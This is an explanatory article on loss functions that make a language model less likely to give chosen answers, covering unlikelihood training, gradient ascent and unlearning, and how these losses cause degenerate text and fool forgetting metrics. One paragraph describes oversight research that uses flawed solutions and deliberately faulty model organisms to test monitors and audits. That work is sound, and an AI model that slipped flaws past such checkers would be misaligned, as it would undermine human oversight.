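# Loss functions that train a language model away from correct or unwanted answers, and how they damage its output

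## What it means to train a model against an answer

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next in a text. Developers train it on large amounts of writing by adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. A loss function scores the model's performance on an example as one number, and training adjusts the weights to lower that number. The usual loss falls when the training text becomes more probable, but a smaller family of losses falls when some chosen text becomes less probable.

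Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, use the name negative learning for any training that makes selected outputs less likely. An influential early example is the unlikelihood loss, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to reduce repetition. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe negative learning as now widespread, with developers using it to suppress private, harmful or copyrighted content, to penalise replies that raters rejected, and to push a model towards answers it has not tried yet. Developers can also use it to get wrong answers on purpose. Its weakness is that the loss makes one answer less likely without determining what replaces it, which may be another sensible answer or nonsense.

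### From scores to words

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fixed list of whole words would miss some, because the number of distinct words keeps growing as one collects more text (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Tokens can combine into words that were not in the training text. To keep the arithmetic short, the example below treats every word as a single token.

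For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by the total, which makes them sum to one:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

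Suppose that a model has read "The capital of France is" and has only five tokens to choose from.

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4.50 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Lyon | 1.61 | 5 | 0.05 |
| London | 1.10 | 3 | 0.03 |
| the | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| of | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last two are function words, which mainly serve a grammatical role. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but its probabilities also sum to 1, so any probability Paris loses must go to other tokens.

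The model still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here Paris, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next position. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of the same book, say the results tend to be generic and repetitive. Most systems therefore sample, which means they draw a token at random according to the probabilities. In the example, a sampler would return Paris nine times in ten and a function word one time in fifty. A long reply takes hundreds of draws, so some of them will probably return improbable tokens. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the many odd, improbable tokens together have enough probability to produce weird sentences.

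Ordinary training uses the likelihood loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the training text continues with "Paris", the loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. If it continues with "Lyon", the loss is 3.00, and with "of" it is 4.61. The lower the probability the model gave the token, the larger the loss and the stronger the correction. One training step pushes the correct token's logit up in proportion to one minus its probability, and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability.

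### Three ways to move a model off Paris

The most direct way to stop the model from answering "Paris" is to lower the probability of Paris. The unlikelihood loss does this with the formula −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token to avoid. At the start, p is 0.90 and the loss is 2.30. When p has dropped to 0.01, the loss is also 0.01, so there is little left to reduce. Gradient ascent, a cruder version of the same idea, runs ordinary training in reverse.

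Both formulas contain the probability of Paris and nothing else. Here are three places where training might end up:

| | Paris | Lyon | London | the | of | Loss | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Lyon | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Lyon |
| Old proportions kept | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.297 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.01 | Lyon |
| Mostly "of" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | of |

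The loss is the same in every row, so training does not favor any of them, even though someone who wanted a believable wrong answer would accept the top row and reject the bottom one. Wang and colleagues write that the standard negative objective "specifies no learning target".

If training could lower the logit of Paris and change nothing else, it would produce the middle row. The other four tokens would keep their old ratios, and Lyon would overtake Paris when both had a probability of one third. Until then, greedy decoding would still return "Paris", so a test of greedy answers would show no progress and then a sudden switch. In real training, every logit is computed from the same weights, so an update aimed at Paris changes the other logits too.

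Training against Paris also leaves open how far its probability should fall. Suppose the aim is to imitate a model that never saw certain documents, and that such a model would still give Paris 0.40 because other documents mention it. A proof in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) implies that forcing Paris down to 0.01 leaves the two models at least 0.39 apart in total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one set of answers. The distance stays at least 0.39 however the trained model divides the remaining probability among Lyon, London and the function words.

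Another approach is to raise the probability of a specific alternative. The developer writes "Lyon" into the training data as though it were correct and applies the ordinary likelihood loss, which also lowers the probability of "Paris". If one step moved the logits by the amounts described above, Lyon would go from 0.05 to 0.24 and Paris from 0.90 to 0.67, and further steps would move Lyon's probability towards 1. This method specifies which answer the model should give instead, but somebody has to supply a wrong answer for every question.

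Instead of a city, the named alternative can be a stock refusal such as "I don't know", or a flat distribution in which every candidate is equally likely. Cong and colleagues treat both as targets that a developer assigns by hand, and a bad choice of target causes damage of its own. In the example, a flat distribution would give each token a probability of 0.20, so a sampler would return a function word 40% of the time.

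The remaining option is to let the model answer and reward any reply other than "Paris". Out of a hundred samples, about ninety would be "Paris" and get no reward. Of the other ten, five would be "Lyon", three "London" and two function words. "Lyon" gains the most because it is the most frequent rewarded answer. This is an advantage over lowering the probability of "Paris" without regard to what replaces it, since the replacement comes from answers the model already tends to give. But "of" gets the same reward as "Lyon", so the developer needs a further reward for sense or fluency. The method is also slow to start when the model is nearly certain of its answer, because almost no samples are rewarded. In practice, it also includes some negative learning, since the usual algorithms lower the probability of samples that score below average.

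### Who wants a model to avoid an answer

Writers of multiple-choice tests need distractors, the wrong options that tempt a student who half knows the subject. Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, give the example of a question about H₂O. Carbon, nitrogen and helium are wrong and on topic, but hydrogen and oxygen are better distractors because the compound contains them. In their tests, some models trained specially to write distractors offered the correct answer as one at rates of up to 37 per cent. GPT-3.5, an old general-purpose model that they only prompted with instructions and examples, almost never did. Six evaluators rated a small set of 30 questions for difficulty on a five-point scale, and gave the best prompted version 3.51 and the original tests' options 3.28. A test writer with access to a capable model can probably ask it for wrong answers without training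 it specially.

Asking a model to withhold an answer does not help people who want to remove the knowledge permanently. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, list their motives as privacy law, copyright suits, companies' rules about data, and the wish to keep help with things like bomb-making out of reach. This work is called unlearning. Yoon and colleagues would reserve that word for producing a model that nobody could distinguish from one retrained without the data in question. Much of the work called unlearning has the looser aim of suppressing the answer, overwriting it or training the model to refuse. They also show how hard it is to define what a model should forget. For example, if it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

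Researchers also need wrong answers to study oversight, meaning how people or other models check a model's work. They use flawed solutions to test whether a checker catches the flaw, and models with a known fault, called model organisms, to test whether an audit finds it. The wrong answers have to be coherent for this purpose, because a false proof that turns into gibberish on its second line doesn't test the checker.

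### What comes out instead of Paris

"The capital of France is Lyon" is a plausible wrong answer because it is fluent, it names a French city, and the original model already gave it some probability. In unlearning, a plausible wrong answer can be the desired result. Cong and colleagues asked several models to name an invented person from a standard benchmark, a leadership writer born in Taipei. The original model gave the name in its training data, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. A model retrained without that data answered "Chien-Ming Li", which is wrong but plausible.

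"The capital of France is the colour my sister chose for her kitchen" is a fluent off-distribution reply, because it is grammatical but the original model would almost never have produced it for this prompt. Refusals are often replies of this kind too. A model may decline in good English to name the capital of France when its earlier version would hardly ever have done so. Whether this counts as damage depends on who trained the model and why.

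Degenerate text is repetitive, broken or meaningless, as in "The capital of France is of of of of". It is as far off-distribution as the kitchen sentence, but any reader can see the fault at once, and nobody on the list above has a use for it.

A test could search each reply for the word "Paris" and pass any reply that doesn't contain it. "Lyon", "the kitchen" and "of of of of" would all get the same mark, because the test checks only whether the word appears. It would also pass "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands", even though that reveals the answer.

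Published measures are more elaborate, but many have the same flaw. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to a small Llama model and then asked it about the professions of an invented author's parents. The model just repeated the word "always". This reply scored 0.00, the best possible result, on three common measures of forgetting: the probability of the original answer, its word overlap with the reply (ROUGE-L), and the truth ratio, which compares the probability of the correct answer with that of incorrect ones. After training with a gentler loss, a model answered a question about another author's language with "She mainly writes in English", the fact it was supposed to forget. The overlap score still dropped from 1.00 to 0.20 because the wording had changed.

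The right score to aim for is that of a model retrained without the data, which can be well above zero. In experiments by Cong and colleagues on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the retrained model's replies still had a word overlap of about 40 per cent with the answers it had never seen, presumably because sensible replies to the same question share many words. Gradient ascent lowered the overlap to 26 per cent, well below the score of the retrained model it was supposed to imitate, although the lower score looks like better forgetting on a chart.

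Cong and colleagues also had another language model grade 200 replies from 0 to 5 on how far their meaning was from the forgotten answer and, separately, on how natural their language was. A method that combines gradient ascent with a term to protect other knowledge scored 4.5 for distance, almost the same as the retrained model's 4.6. For naturalness it scored only 1.2, compared with the retrained model's 4.6, so the distance score alone would have missed the damage to its language.

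The failures a study can detect still depend on the scales it uses. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) separates recalled facts from plausible errors, but has a single class for unrelated or incoherent content, so the kitchen reply and "of of of of" would be classed together. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, reports whether a reply properly declines and whether it leaks the answer, with naturalness as an auxiliary check. Lyon and "of of of of" would get the same two reported scores, since neither reply declines or leaks the answer. The grading instructions in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) would separate all three replies, because fluency and relevance are graded separately. But only refusals can get top marks for relevance, and Lyon, the reply a test writer would want, could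 get no more than 3 out of 10.

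## 2019: the unlikelihood loss

The unlikelihood loss began as a way to fix repetitive text. In 2019, a chatbot trained on real conversations would answer many different messages with the same "I don't know". Language models continuing a Wikipedia article often got stuck repeating themselves, including GPT-2, then a state-of-the-art model. Two groups responded that year by training models against the unwanted text, though neither was trying to get wrong answers.

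### Training against whole replies

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, worked with small recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. They trained them on technical-support chats, telephone conversations and film subtitles, looked for replies the models should not give, and then alternated two updates:

bad reply: weights ← weights − η × gradient of ln P(bad reply given the message)

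real reply: weights ← weights + η × λ × gradient of ln P(real reply given the message)

Here η is the step size. The update on the bad reply amounts to gradient ascent. The update on the real reply is ordinary training on the original conversations, with a weight λ of 0.1 or 1. In early trials, He and Glass found that the model needed this second update to keep its old abilities, so they added it. Unlearning researchers now call such a term a retain loss.

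One fault He and Glass tackled was malicious replies. They wrote 500 hostile sentences, such as "you are stupid", and searched for the message most likely to draw each one out of the model. A sentence counted as a hit if the model gave its words a higher probability than it gave the words of real replies on average. They trained the model against each sentence until it was no longer a hit. On the subtitle data, the hit rate fell from 40.7% to 5.8%. On a separate list of 500 similar sentences not used in training, it fell from 36.6% to 12.2%, so the penalty also affected related wording.

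To check for damage, they measured perplexity on real conversations. Perplexity is e raised to the average likelihood loss per token, and lower is better. It rose from 70.8 to 77.9 on the subtitles but barely changed on the telephone data. When they added 500 paraphrases of the hostile sentences to the subtitle run, perplexity ended at 68.8, lower than before any negative training, so the damage did not simply grow with the number of penalised sentences.

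To reduce the other fault, monotony, He and Glass counted the model's recent replies during training. They treated any reply that exceeded a set share of the total as a negative example, a text that training should make less probable. On the telephone data, the most common reply's share of the model's output fell from 37.4% to 9.8%, close to the 10.0% in the real conversations. On the subtitles, it fell from 20% to 0.6%, while perplexity rose from 70.8 to 75.7.

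A bad reply consists mostly of harmless words, and this rule penalises all of them. He and Glass found that words common in the hostile list sometimes became improbable in ordinary conversation. They fixed this by exempting "you", "i", "me", "are", "to", "do" and the marker that ends a sentence. The marker was a bigger problem in the work on monotony. It occurs in every negative example, so the model learned to avoid ending its sentences and produced strings like "a real valid deterrent crime crime yeah". Removing the penalty on the marker made replies extremely short, so they reduced it to a tenth instead. If they set the permitted share for any one reply too low, the output again became long or ungrammatical, and some of the more varied replies were unrelated to the message.

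Human raters then compared 300 replies per data set from the original and retrained models. On the telephone data, they preferred the retrained model in 36.4% of cases and the original in 18.3%, with ties in the rest. He and Glass report a significant win on all three data sets, but on the subtitles raters preferred the retrained model in 22.6% of cases and the original in 19.0%. This difference, about 68 replies to 57, could easily be chance.

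### The unlikelihood formula

Later the same year, Welleck and colleagues applied the penalty to single tokens instead of whole replies. They had a conventionally trained model continue passages from Wikipedia by greedy decoding. In its continuations, 43% of the n-grams (runs of n tokens) were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Given a sentence about a song in several languages, the model listed a few languages and then wrote "Portuguese" over and over. Even when it predicted only one token after a human-written passage, its top choice had already occurred in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word.

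Their token-level loss adds a penalty to the usual likelihood loss at every position in the training text:

loss = −ln p(true next token) − α × sum of ln(1 − p(c)) over every token c in C

The set C holds the negative examples for that position, and α sets their weight in the loss. When α is zero, training is ordinary. Welleck and colleagues fill C with every token that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next token. No one has to label these examples, because they come from the training text. This choice also discourages overused common words, because they are the most likely to have appeared already.

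After "The capital of France is", C would contain "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is". The loss would make those words less likely and "Paris", the true next token, more likely. In its original use, the loss thus discourages repetitive output like "of of of of". It was later used to train models away from correct answers, which means putting "Paris" into C.

### What one step does

The effect of the penalty on each logit follows from two derivatives. Let p be the probability of the penalised token and p_j the probability of some other token j. If the loss is −ln(1 − p), its derivative with respect to p is 1 ÷ (1 − p). The softmax function determines how p responds to the logits: its derivative is p(1 − p) with respect to the token's own logit, and −p × p_j with respect to the logit of token j. Multiplying gives the gradient:

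penalised token: p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p

any other token j: −p × p_j ÷ (1 − p)

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the penalised token's logit goes down by p and the logit of each other token j goes up by p × p_j ÷ (1 − p). The fraction p_j ÷ (1 − p) is token j's share of the probability outside the penalised token. The upward pushes therefore add up to p, split among the other tokens in proportion to these shares.

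Here is one step of size 1 against Paris, with the logits treated as numbers that training can set freely and without the likelihood term:

| Token | Old probability | Change in logit | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.90 | −0.90 | 3.60 | 0.72 |
| Lyon | 0.05 | +0.45 | 2.06 | 0.16 |
| London | 0.03 | +0.27 | 1.37 | 0.08 |
| the | 0.01 | +0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| of | 0.01 | +0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

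Lyon had half of the remaining probability, so it gets half of the upward push. The step takes it from five times as likely as "of" to about seven times as likely. Two more steps bring Paris down to 0.32 and Lyon up to 0.46, which makes Lyon the greedy choice. On free logits, the loss favours the most likely of the existing alternatives, which suits someone who wants a believable wrong answer. In a real model, the shared weights can lead to a different result.

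The push on Paris is equal to its probability, so it fades as training succeeds. At 0.90 the push is 0.90, and at 0.01, where the loss is almost flat, it is only 0.01. Gradient ascent lowers ln p instead, and its push on the token's own logit is 1 − p, which grows as the token becomes rarer. One step of size 1 would take Paris only from 0.90 to 0.89, but at 0.01 the push would be 0.99, and it would stay near that strength however rare the token became. For a single token, both rules move the weights in the same direction, but the unlikelihood step is p ÷ (1 − p) times as long, which is nine times at 0.90 and one ninety-ninth at 0.01. In their work on malice, He and Glass avoided the worst effects of gradient ascent's persistent push by stopping as soon as a sentence was no longer a hit, whereas the unlikelihood push weakens without a stopping rule.

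A push that grows with p can also harm fluency. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to avoid careless reasoning, points out that tokens with a probability above 0.9 are mostly punctuation, prepositions and parts of fixed phrases. If the penalty lands on one of these by mistake, the push is nearly at full strength. The paper replaces −ln(1 − p) with 1 ÷ (2 − p), for which the push is p(1 − p) ÷ (2 − p)². This is greatest when p is about two thirds and vanishes as p approaches 1. At 0.90 it is 0.07, less than a tenth of the original push. The change protects commas, but it would also protect a well-known correct answer such as Paris, because the model gives that a high probability too.

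In the full token-level loss, the likelihood term also pushes the logit of every wrong token j down by p_j, while the penalty pushes it up by α × p × p_j ÷ (1 − p). With α at 1 and one negative example, these cancel when p is 0.5. If the negative example has more than half of the probability, the logits of all the other tokens rise, including tokens that make no sense at that point. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) gives this as a reason why the token-level loss works poorly.

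### Penalising the model's own continuations

The token-level loss trains the model only on contexts from human-written text. When the model generates its own text, it soon reaches contexts that no human wrote, such as a sentence it has already repeated twice. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level version, which is on-policy, meaning that it trains on text the current model has just produced.

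Each sequence-level update starts with 50 tokens of real text, which the model continues greedily for 100 more. If a token in the continuation is part of an n-gram that has already appeared, it becomes the only member of C at its position. Everywhere else C is empty and there is no penalty. The loss is the sum of −ln(1 − p) over the repeated tokens, with no likelihood term, since there is no correct continuation to compare with. About half of the updates use this loss. The other half use whichever token-level loss the model had in its earlier training, and these updates serve as a retain loss.

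Decoding 100 tokens for every example is slow, so Welleck and colleagues used the sequence-level loss only to fine-tune models that were already trained. They report that repetition dropped substantially after fewer than 1,500 updates, whereas the original training took up to 150,000.

### The experiment

Welleck and colleagues trained their main model, a 16-layer transformer, on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words. They tested it with greedy decoding and with beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations (here ten) and returns the one with the highest score. The table shows the share of four-token runs that were repeats, measured on the test articles.

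| Training | Repeats, greedy | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

Penalising the model's own loops reduced repetition far more than the token-level loss, which penalises earlier words in human text. It also did not raise perplexity, whereas the token-level loss raised it by about one point. Welleck and colleagues report a 97% overall reduction in repetition, but that figure compares the new model using beam search with the old one using greedy decoding. With greedy decoding on both, the reduction is 87%.

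Nucleus sampling already removed much of the repetition without new training. It draws each token from the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, the likelihood-only model repeated 1.5% of its four-token runs. Training with both unlikelihood losses cut this to 0.07% under the same sampling, well below the human rate, and the model used about 32,000 different words, compared with about 20,000 in the human text.

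Crowdworkers judged which of two continuations was more natural. They preferred the model trained with both losses to the likelihood-only model in 82% of comparisons when both models used beam search. The figure was 71% with the sequence-level loss alone and 57% with the token-level loss alone, but the 57% came from only 30 comparisons and is not statistically significant.

The evidence that unlikelihood training beats better decoding is weaker. Crowdworkers preferred the model with both losses to nucleus sampling from the likelihood-only model 59% of the time, and to beam blocking, which forbids any four-token run from appearing twice, 60% of the time. Neither result is significant. A small group of language researchers preferred it 83% and 74% of the time, respectively. Both of those results are significant, but they come from only 36 and 34 comparisons. Crowdworkers still preferred the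 human original to this model's output 64% of the time.

Welleck and colleagues also fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2 with the sequence-level loss. Repeats fell from 50.6% to 4.2%, and perplexity improved from 20.75 to 18.49, which they describe as maintaining the model's quality. But the original GPT-2 had not been trained specifically on these articles. Ordinary fine-tuning on them lowered perplexity to 15.82, nearly three points better than fine-tuning with the penalty, though it left repeats at 46.0%.

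Another test penalised tokens at random. Penalising 10% of the tokens in the model's own continuations, whether or not they were repeats, still cut greedy repetition on the validation articles from 42.9% to 25.3%. This may be partly because so many of those tokens were repeats that a random choice often hit one. Penalising 90% of the tokens did not reduce greedy repetition, which was 43.4%, but it halved the number of different words in the greedy continuations and raised perplexity by about two points.

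Welleck and colleagues conclude that the likelihood loss is a main cause of degenerate text, because adding a different objective reduces the problem. The inference is weak, since a penalty on repeats would reduce repeats whatever caused them. The practical finding that the penalty reduces repetition is better supported. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 with the sequence-level loss and got greedy repetition of 5.6% on the small model and 2.4% on the medium one. The small model's result varied widely over five runs (standard deviation 3.3 points). Adding updates that reward the model for text without repeats lowered the small model's repetition to about 0.5%.

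### Loops in current models

Repetition did not disappear as models grew. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that 26.6% of greedy outputs from a Llama model consisted largely of repeated segments. The share rose to about 63% after pruning, which removes parts of a network so that it needs less computing power. In tests on pruned models with nucleus sampling, the token-level unlikelihood loss reduced degenerate outputs from 7.3% to 5.4% on an 8-billion-parameter model but increased them from 1.1% to 1.5% on a 13-billion-parameter one. Such penalties don't show the model what to write instead, so Lee and colleagues pair each loop with a good continuation from the same starting point. This method cut the rates to 2.2% on the smaller model and 0.5% on the larger one.

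Repetition has become a problem again in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) traces their loops to the same degeneration that researchers were trying to prevent in 2019. These models often repeat whole steps of an argument, so filtering duplicated phrases out of the training data does less to prevent the loops.

In *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, He, Yi and colleagues (2026) use the 2019 loss almost unchanged against these loops. They collect failed solutions to mathematics problems, find a passage that occurs at least three times, and penalise part of the third occurrence in its original context. They exclude the tokens that end a reply from the penalty, which avoids the trouble He and Glass had with the end-of-sentence marker. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, adding this loss to an existing training method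 cut the share of replies that hit the length limit from 7.55% to 2.92%, but accuracy on competition problems rose only from 22.99% to 23.66%.

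## 2019 to 2021: penalising contradictions and correct answers

A program can find repeated words by comparing strings, so the first experiments with the unlikelihood loss did not need people to label the negative examples. Contradictions and correct answers are harder to find this way because they depend on what a sentence means. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups used the same formula but took their negative examples from human labels, exam answer keys and rules of grammar.

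### Contradictions in dialogue

In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied unlikelihood training to a chatbot trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments. They first penalised faults that a program can count, and found that penalising one fault could make another worse. In conversations based on Wikipedia articles, penalising copying cut the share of copied n-grams from 44.1% to 22.9%, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%.

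To train against contradictions, Li and colleagues used a collection of sentence pairs with labels derived from crowdworkers' annotations. The second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral. The 110,000 contradicting pairs were the negative examples, and the loss penalised every token of the second sentence, given the first. On the other pairs, they used the ordinary likelihood loss. These pairs share much of the vocabulary of the contradictions, which probably protected harmless words from the damage He and Glass had seen.

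The table shows the perplexity of the second sentence on test pairs, where a higher number means a less probable sentence.

| Second sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the first, same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Follows from the first, paired by label only | 17.5 | 26.6 |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Contradicts the first | 12.5 | 248.9 |

Before this training, the model assigned higher probability to contradictions than to neutral sentences. Li and colleagues attributed this to the many words a contradiction shares with the sentence it contradicts. Given a neutral sentence and a contradiction, the model gave the neutral one the lower perplexity 18% of the time before training and 78% afterwards. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9, but some consistent sentences also became clearly less likely, as the second row shows. The effect was weaker with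 a whole conversation as context, where the neutral sentence had the lower perplexity 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%.

Two examples suggest that the model learned more than a list of words to avoid. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when it followed "I do not like running though", but lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when it followed "I do like running though". All these figures measure the probability of sentences that Li and colleagues supplied. They had people rate the models trained against repetition and overused words, but not the one trained against contradictions, so it is unclear what that model would write instead of a contradiction.

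Lowering the probability of a bad sentence doesn't guarantee that a good one becomes more probable than it. In *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples* (2020), Noji and Takamura applied the unlikelihood loss to ungrammatical words, such as "are" where the sentence needs "is", and compared it with margin losses. A margin loss penalises the model until the log-probability of the correct sentence exceeds that of the wrong one by a set amount. It therefore needs a correct sentence for comparison, which the unlikelihood loss does not.

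### Wrong options for exam questions

The clearest early case of a loss against correct answers comes from Chung, Chan and Fan (2020), in *A BERT-based Distractor Generation Scheme with Multi-tasking and Negative Answer Training Strategies*. They adapted BERT, an early language model designed to fill blanks, to read a passage, a question and the correct answer and then write a distractor. Their training data, RACE, comes from English exams for Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 and includes the wrong options that the test writers used. The trained model sometimes wrote the correct answer, or something very close to it, as a distractor. To discourage this they added what they call an answer negative loss:

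loss = −log₂ p(next token of the human distractor) − sum of log₂(1 − p(a)) over every token a in the correct answer

The first part is the likelihood loss, and the second is the unlikelihood penalty with the answer's tokens as negative examples.

The penalty applies to the answer's tokens regardless of its meaning. One RACE question asks why Mr King wanted to send away Henry, a bookshop assistant, and the answer is "Because Henry was too lazy." The sentence "The young man never did any work" gives the same reason but contains none of the penalised words. "Because Henry was too honest" would be a good distractor, yet the loss penalises four of its five words.

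Welleck and colleagues had excluded the correct next token from the penalised set, but this formula does not. If a human distractor also begins with "Because", the first part of the loss raises that token's probability and the second lowers it. Where both act on the same prediction, the loss for that token is −log₂ p − log₂(1 − p), which is smallest when the token's probability p is 0.5. The model could then never become confident of a word that the distractor and the answer share.

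Chung and colleagues also added a parallel task, in which the model predicts all the words of the distractor at once, without the earlier ones as input. They hoped this would make the model attend more to the passage as a whole. The table gives their results on RACE.

| Source of the options | Near-copies of the answer | BLEU 1 | Question-answering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 115 | 35.30 | 73.96% |
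| With parallel task | 57 | 39.81 | 74.34% |
| With parallel task and penalty | 43 | 39.52 | 74.05% |
| Human test writers | 12 | – | 78.00% |

BLEU 1 measures how many of the words in a distractor also occur in the human-written distractors. A near-copy is a distractor whose BLEU 1 score against the correct answer is above 0.95. The last column shows how accurately a separate model answered the questions when given the generated options. Chung and colleagues took lower accuracy to mean better distractors.

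The basic model copied the answer in 115 of the 12,284 test items, or fewer than 1%. Adding the parallel task reduced this to 57, and adding the penalty as well reduced it to 43. If the last two counts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of 14 or more about one time in six. Both models worked on the same items, so an item-by-item comparison could give a firmer result, but Chung and colleagues report only the totals. They also did not test the penalty without the parallel task.

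The changes in the other two columns are too small to interpret. The BLEU figures come from runs that weighted the parallel task differently, at 6 without the penalty and 7 with it. When the weights were equal, adding the penalty raised BLEU 1 at two of the seven settings and lowered it at five, never by more than 0.55. Accuracy changed by 0.29 points, but the standard error of an accuracy figure would be about 0.4 points even with all 12,284 items.

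Accuracy is also a poor measure of this penalty. A distractor that repeats the correct answer confuses the question-answering model and lowers its accuracy, so it counts as a good distractor. Of the three models, the basic one produced the most copies, and its distractors led to the lowest accuracy. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) objects more broadly that grading distractors this way assumes machines behave like learners.

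The results suggest that the penalty did little damage to the text, though nobody rated fluency directly. BLEU 4, which counts matching runs of four words and would probably drop if sentences became incoherent, fell only from 13.56 to 13.28. A likely reason is that every training step also included a human-written distractor, so the model could shift the removed probability to sensible text.

### Distractors that students choose

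Later work on distractors used a different negative example. Lee, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the wrong options that students fall for. They used data from a Korean learning platform on how often students chose each option in questions about Python, databases and machine learning to train a ranker that predicts which of two distractors would attract more students. The ranker was right on 70% of a sample of 60 questions, about the same as two professors (71.7%).

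Lee and colleagues then used the ranker to help order a larger set of distractors, and trained the writing model on them, first with the likelihood loss and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. Lee and colleagues used weak distractors as the rejected texts, whereas Chung and colleagues had penalised the correct answer.

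Fifteen college students took a 40-question test in which each question had one distractor from each of four models. They chose distractors from the DPO model 86 times, from GPT-3.5 82 times, from the model before DPO 74 times and from GPT-4o 45 times. The DPO model's lead over GPT-3.5 is too small to mean much with so few students.

Options that are actually correct also attract students, and DPO made the model generate more of them. On machine-learning questions that asked for a correct statement, DPO lowered the share of generated options that were really wrong from 77% to 63%, while GPT-4o's share was 90%. Lee and colleagues describe the general decline as a trade-off for more confusing distractors. The problem resembles the answer copying of 2020, since the most tempting wrong answers are often close to the right one.

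Alhazmi and colleagues' prompting method needs no such training, and the version that generates a rationale with each distractor also beat recent distractor-writing models on six benchmarks.

### The true word as the wrong completion

Adding "not" to a factual sentence makes its correct completion wrong, but BERT often completed both "The capital of Cuba is" and "The capital of Cuba is not" with "Havana". In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) used the unlikelihood loss to make the true word improbable in the negated sentence without affecting the original.

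They took sentences from Wikipedia, negated them with grammatical rules, blanked out a word (typically the object) and penalised the model for predicting the original word. A native speaker checked 100 of the negated sentences and found 94 correct. But a model can't always know that a negated sentence from running text is false. For instance, "He did not advocate navigational improvements on the Sangamon River" could be true of many people, and "improvements" would then be a good completion.

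Hosseini and colleagues therefore put the original sentence before the negated one as grounding. The model would read "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational", and the loss would penalise "soul", because that completion contradicts the first sentence whether or not humans have souls.

With this grounding, a model could reduce the loss by avoiding any word it has just read. The training data therefore included pairs in which the second sentence repeated the first without adding a negation. On these pairs, a distillation term penalised any departure from the original BERT's probabilities for the blank. Hosseini and colleagues also applied this term to ordinary Wikipedia sentences, as what would now be called a retain loss, to preserve the model's general knowledge of language.

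They tested the model on four sets of negated facts and counted how often its top choice was the true, and therefore wrong, word. These are the averages:

| Training | Errors on negated facts |
|---|---|
| Original BERT | 9.0% |
| Distillation only | 8.0% |
| Distillation and penalty, no grounding | 8.1% |
| Distillation and penalty, with grounding | 3.9% |

Without grounding, the penalty had no effect beyond that of distillation. With grounding, errors fell by more than half, and recall of the facts in their ordinary form stayed about the same. For the larger version of BERT, errors did not fall at the same learning rate. At ten times that rate, they fell only from 9.2% to 7.7%, while correct answers on the ordinary facts dropped from 19.4% to 15.7%.

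The error rate measures only whether the true word is still the top choice, so any replacement counts as a success. Among the replacements Hosseini and colleagues list, the top choice for "iOS is not developed by" changed from Apple to Microsoft, which is the kind of answer a test writer would want. For "Charles Nodier did not die in", the words "vain", "error" and "doubt" replaced Paris. "Did not die in vain" is good English, but it is no longer about where Nodier died.

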